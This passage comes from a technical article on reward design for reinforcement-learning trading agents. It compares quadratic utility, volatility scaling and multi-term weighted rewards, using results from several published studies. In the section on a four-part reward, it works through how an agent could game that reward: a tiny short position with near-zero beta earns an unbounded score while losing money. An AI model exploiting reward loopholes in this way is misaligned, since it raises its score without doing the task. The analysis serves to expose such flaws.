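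This fits Steinmeister's results. The traders rewarded for returns learned the same policy and traded the least, while those rewarded with the differential Sharpe ratio kept changing their positions and, in one of his two accounts, did no better than Treasury bills. It also means his experiment may show only that the profit reward was better at teaching a trader to hold a rising index.

The other two studies need a different explanation. Liu and Yang's agents held equal amounts of long and short positions, so the effects of a general rise in prices would largely have cancelled out. Bertašius's profit agents made 92 long trades and 94 short ones on average, which doesn't look like they were following one long trend. However, the counts don't show how long each position lasted. The Sortino agents leaned long, with 224 long trades and 49 short ones.

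## Replacing the ratio with a risk penalty or a weighted reward

An agent rewarded for profit may trade well, but if it can choose its bet sizes, it will usually bet as much as the designer allows. To control risk without a ratio, the designer can subtract a risk penalty from each return, let a formula set position sizes, or make the reward a sum of several terms with fixed weights.

### Quadratic utility

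The simplest penalty is proportional to the square of the return:

$$g_t = R_t - \frac{\lambda}{2}R_t^2,$$

where $R_t$ is the return above the risk-free rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a form of quadratic utility. Another form penalises the variance. For daily trading the two are almost the same, because the average return is tiny compared with the standard deviation.

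The differential Sharpe ratio is also quadratic in the latest return. Multiplying it by the positive factor $(B-A^2)^{3/2}/B$ makes the comparison easy:

| Term | Differential Sharpe ratio, rescaled | Quadratic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Return | $R$ | $R$ |
| Squared return | $-\frac{A}{2B}R^2$ | $-\frac{\lambda}{2}R^2$ |
| Constant | $-\frac{A}{2}$ | 0 |

The differential Sharpe ratio therefore acts like a quadratic utility whose $\lambda$ equals $A/B$ and changes with the agent's recent results. After losses, it rewards variance and holding cash. Quadratic utility with a fixed, positive $\lambda$ avoids both, because variance always lowers the reward and a flat position always earns zero.

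The reward still has the fault of peaking, now at a return of $1/\lambda$. A fixed $\lambda$ at least keeps the peak in the same place after a lucky run, and a designer can remove the peak by squaring only the losses.

The designer now has to choose $\lambda$, which determines position size. If a strategy has mean return $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at normal size, the best size is about $m/(\lambda\sigma^2)$ times normal. The daily trader in the earlier examples should trade at normal size when $\lambda$ is 5, double size when it is 2.5 and half size when it is 10. At the best size, the average reward is about $S^2/(2\lambda)$, where $S$ is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per step. An agent that can freely choose its size therefore still earns the most reward from the signals with the highest Sharpe ratio.

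If positions have a fixed size, $\lambda$ determines which trades are worth making. In an earlier example, a signal predicted a return of 0.06 standard deviations on half of all days and 0.01 on the other half. With a daily standard deviation of 1%, an agent should trade every day if $\lambda$ is below 2, only on the better days if it is between 2 and 12, and never if it is above 12.

For small returns, quadratic utility is almost identical to the manipulation-proof measure with $\rho = \lambda$, so $\lambda$ from 2 to 4 is a reasonable starting point when returns are written as fractions. However, quadratic utility penalises crashes less. With $\lambda = 3$, it ranks the strategy that usually earns 1% a month and occasionally loses 50% above cash, whereas the manipulation-proof measure with $\rho = 3$ ranks it below cash.

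### A currency trader with a variance penalty

Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading*, replaced the differential Sharpe ratio with quadratic utility because the Sharpe ratio penalises returns above $B/A$. They set $\lambda$ to the average return divided by the variance, $\mu/\sigma^2$, which is the value that makes the trader's current amount of risk the best one. Their learning algorithm then weights each return by

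$$1-\lambda(R-\mu).$$

This weight reaches zero at $R = \mu + \sigma^2/\mu$, the average squared return divided by the average return, which is the same threshold they wanted to avoid. With this $\lambda$, the algorithm weights returns exactly as it would under the differential Sharpe ratio, apart from a constant factor. The difference is that they estimated $\lambda$ once, from the training data, so later losses could not reverse the penalty. The rule would still give a negative $\lambda$ to a trader that lost money in training.

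They tested the reward on 36 currency pairs with daily prices from December 2010 to October 2021, using the first third for training. The agent used Moody's recurrent approach and kept learning during the test, which lasted about seven and a half years. It paid the quoted spread at 5 pm in New York, when spreads are widest, and paid or received overnight interest on its positions.

The agent had a yearly information ratio of 0.52, which in this study is a Sharpe ratio with no interest subtracted. A momentum trader, which followed the sign of a return forecast and ignored costs, had a ratio of 0.40. The gap of 0.12 is small compared with the standard error of about 0.37 for a ratio measured over this period. A third trader, which bought the currency with the higher interest rate, lost money. The experiment included no agent trained on the differential Sharpe ratio, so it can't show whether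 changing the reward helped.

Borrageiro and colleagues also report compound growth of 9.3% a year for the agent and 11.7% for the momentum trader. They appear to have calculated these figures by treating the sum of the daily returns (1.95 and 2.30) as the final value of an account that started at 1. Compounding based on the reported daily averages and standard deviations instead gives about 14% a year for the agent and 2% for the momentum trader, whose returns were much more volatile. For an investor who reinvested, the agent probably did better on both measures.

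In one of their examples, the penalty did not stop the agent from taking a risk that lost money. Without trading costs or overnight interest, the agent mostly held dollars against the Russian rouble, which was losing value. With both included, it switched to holding roubles to collect an interest advantage of roughly 6% a year, but it lost more from the rouble's rapid fall than it earned in interest.

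In their later Bitcoin study, Borrageiro and colleagues used the same utility with $\lambda = 0.00001$. They measured returns in dollars of price change, so the equivalent $\lambda$ for percentage returns depends on the price of Bitcoin. The equivalent is 0.2 at the 2017 peak of $20,000 and 0.03 at the later low of about $3,000. Even at the peak, the penalty would have removed less than 4% of the agent's average profit, so the agent was in effect maximising profit.

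That agent earned a total return of about 350% in under five years, with an information ratio of 1.46. Across 250 random initialisations, the information ratio ranged from 0.22 to 1.76 and averaged between 1.1 and 1.2. A separate rule closed the position whenever the running average reward fell below zero, and this rule probably controlled risk more than the utility did.

### Volatility scaling

Volatility scaling keeps profit as the reward and takes part of the decision about position size away from the agent. The agent chooses a direction or a fraction $F_t$, and the program holds

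$$F_t \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{target}}}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the asset's recent volatility. With a target of 1% a day, a full position is half the normal size when the asset's volatility is 2%, and twice the normal size when it is 0.5%.

The program measures the asset's volatility, not the account's, so the agent's past gains and losses don't affect the formula. Large gains always increase the reward, and holding cash earns zero reward. If every signal has the same Sharpe ratio, this rule also gives the best position sizes under quadratic utility, since $m/(\lambda\sigma^2)$ becomes $S/(\lambda\sigma)$.

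The rule depends on volatility estimates that can be too low. If an asset's prices have the two-month smoothing described earlier, the program would hold 41% more of it. If a crash follows a quiet market, the program also enters the crash with a large position. And as volatility changes, the program has to adjust the position and pay trading costs even if the agent's decision stays the same.

Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, used this reward for 50 futures contracts on commodities, stock indices, bonds and currencies. They trained a separate model for each group of assets, retrained it every five years on all earlier data, and tested it from 2011 to 2019. They compared three learning algorithms with simple rules and combined the contracts in equal-weighted portfolios:

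| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, all contracts | Stock indices | Commodities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Advantage actor-critic | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Policy gradient | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Follow last year's direction | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Always long | 0.06 | 0.69 | −0.73 |

The deep Q-network did best overall. Its lead over the rule that follows last year's direction is about 1.8 standard errors if their returns are independent. But on stock index contracts, always holding beat all three agents, and on commodities, two of the agents did worse than the simple trend rule.

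These results reveal little about the effect of volatility scaling itself, because Zhang and colleagues also applied it to the simple rules and did not train any agents without it. One of their main reasons for using it was that the 50 contracts have very different prices and volatilities, and scaling makes their rewards comparable.

### A four-part reward and its loopholes

A designer can also add several measures of performance together. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that a single measure encourages reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward without trading better. Their reward is

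$$w_1 R_{\text{ann}} - w_2\,d + w_3\,\frac{\bar R-\bar R_b}{\beta} + w_4\,\frac{R_{\text{ann}}-r^f}{\beta}.$$

The first two terms are the annualised return and the downside deviation $d$. The third is the average daily return above that of a benchmark, and the fourth is the annualised return above the risk-free rate, both divided by beta. Beta measures how far the account tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The fourth term without its weight is the Treynor ratio.

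Srivastava and colleagues show that the reward rises with the average return, falls with downside deviation and is differentiable almost everywhere. To show that the reward is bounded, they assume that beta stays above a positive minimum, such as 0.3. But their agent can hold short or neutral positions, so its beta can be negative or close to zero. They also hold beta fixed when they prove that a higher return raises the reward, although a change in position usually changes both the return and beta.

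To see how an agent could exploit this, suppose a market index earns 6% a year with a daily standard deviation of 1%, cash earns nothing and trading is free. The index is also the benchmark, and all four weights are 0.25. The table shows each term before weighting, in percent.

| Position in the index | Return | Downside deviation | Outperformance / beta | Treynor ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
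| 100% long | 6.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 2.83 |
| 100% short | −6.00 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 6.00 | −0.17 |
| 1% short | −0.06 | 0.01 | 2.40 | 6.00 | 2.08 |
| 0.1% short | −0.01 | 0.00 | 23.83 | 6.00 | 7.46 |

The tiny short position loses money and trails the index, but dividing its negative return relative to the index by its small negative beta produces a large positive reward. This reward grows without limit as the position shrinks. Annualising the third term to match the units of the first and fourth would make the problem worse.

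Setting $w_3$ to zero is not enough. The Treynor ratio is 6% in every row, so a losing short position scores as high as a winning long one. An account with a beta of 0.001 that earns 0.1% a year from something unrelated to the market has a Treynor ratio of about 100%.

Setting both $w_3$ and $w_4$ to zero removes these loopholes, but the best choice is then usually either cash or the largest position allowed, because doubling a position roughly doubles both the return and the downside deviation. In the example, the agent would choose cash only if $w_2$ were about nine times $w_1$.

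The experiments don't test the claim about reward hacking. Srivastava and colleagues trained agents with PPO and report, for example, a peak profit of 42% on Nvidia shares with a largest drawdown of 8%, while competing strategies on a commercial platform reached 38% with drawdowns of up to 15%. The researchers did not train the same agent on the Sharpe ratio or on profit alone, or measure whether agents exploited any of the rewards. They describe a search over different weights but give no table of its results.

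### Weighted rewards in currency trading

The euro-dollar study by Bertašius compares a weighted reward with a profit-only reward, keeping all other settings the same. The weighted reward subtracts trading costs, the current drawdown and recent volatility from the profit, with weights in the ratio 1:10:1:5. The main text and the appendix list the terms in different orders, so it is unclear which penalty has the weight of 10.

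| Average over five seeds | Weighted reward | Profit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Gain | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Largest drawdown (share of starting account) | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| Trades | 959 | 186 |

The difference in Sharpe ratios is only about 1.3 standard errors across seeds, but the difference in drawdowns is far too large to come from the choice of seed. Smaller positions alone would not have done as well, since halving the profit agents' positions would have cut their drawdown to about 3.8% but left a gain of only about 4.6%. This is the best evidence here that a weighted reward can improve the balance between profit and drawdown, although it comes from a single year of prices that was also used to select the agents.

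The result also depends heavily on trading costs, which the study may have left out. If each trade was the size of the account, the weighted agents gained about 0.007% per trade, compared with 0.05% for the profit agents. If the reported gains exclude costs, a cost of 0.01% per trade would have turned the weighted agents' profit into a loss. Their returns got worse after about 30 training episodes, which Bertašius suggests may be due to overfitting.

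The drawdown term may encourage some of this trading. It applies at every step until the account recovers, whereas Abbade and Costa's penalty applies only when the drawdown increases. An agent that moves to cash after a loss continues to be penalized, so it has a reason to keep trading.

*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) tests a reward with 11 terms. Profit has a weight of 1. Most penalties, including those for drawdown, frequent trading and adding to losing positions, have weights between 0.01 and 0.12, but a forced closure of the account's positions has a weight of 2. Saidd trained agents on hourly euro-dollar prices from 2022 to 2024 with seven versions of the reward, apparently starting with profit alone and adding terms until all 11 were active.

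| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Return | 28% | 12% | 41% | 43% | 42% | 25% | 57% |
| Largest drawdown | 10.5% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 4.1% | 7.7% | 2.3% |

The full reward did best, but adding terms did not consistently help. Version 2 had a lower Sharpe ratio than version 1, and version 6's was no higher than version 1's. All the figures come from a single random seed and the prices used for training. Saidd set aside prices from 2025 but did not test the agents on them, and makes no claim about performance on new data.

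Other design choices mattered at least as much. With the full reward, switching from a double deep Q-network to an ordinary one lowered the Sharpe ratio from 0.77 to 0.37, slightly below version 1's. Reducing the number of possible actions from ten to three raised the Sharpe ratio to 2.43 but lowered the return to 33%.

The full reward also failed to discourage adding to losing positions. It penalises this more than twice as heavily as adding to winning ones, but the agent trained on it added to losing positions about 40% more than the agent trained on version 1, by Saidd's measure of average depth.
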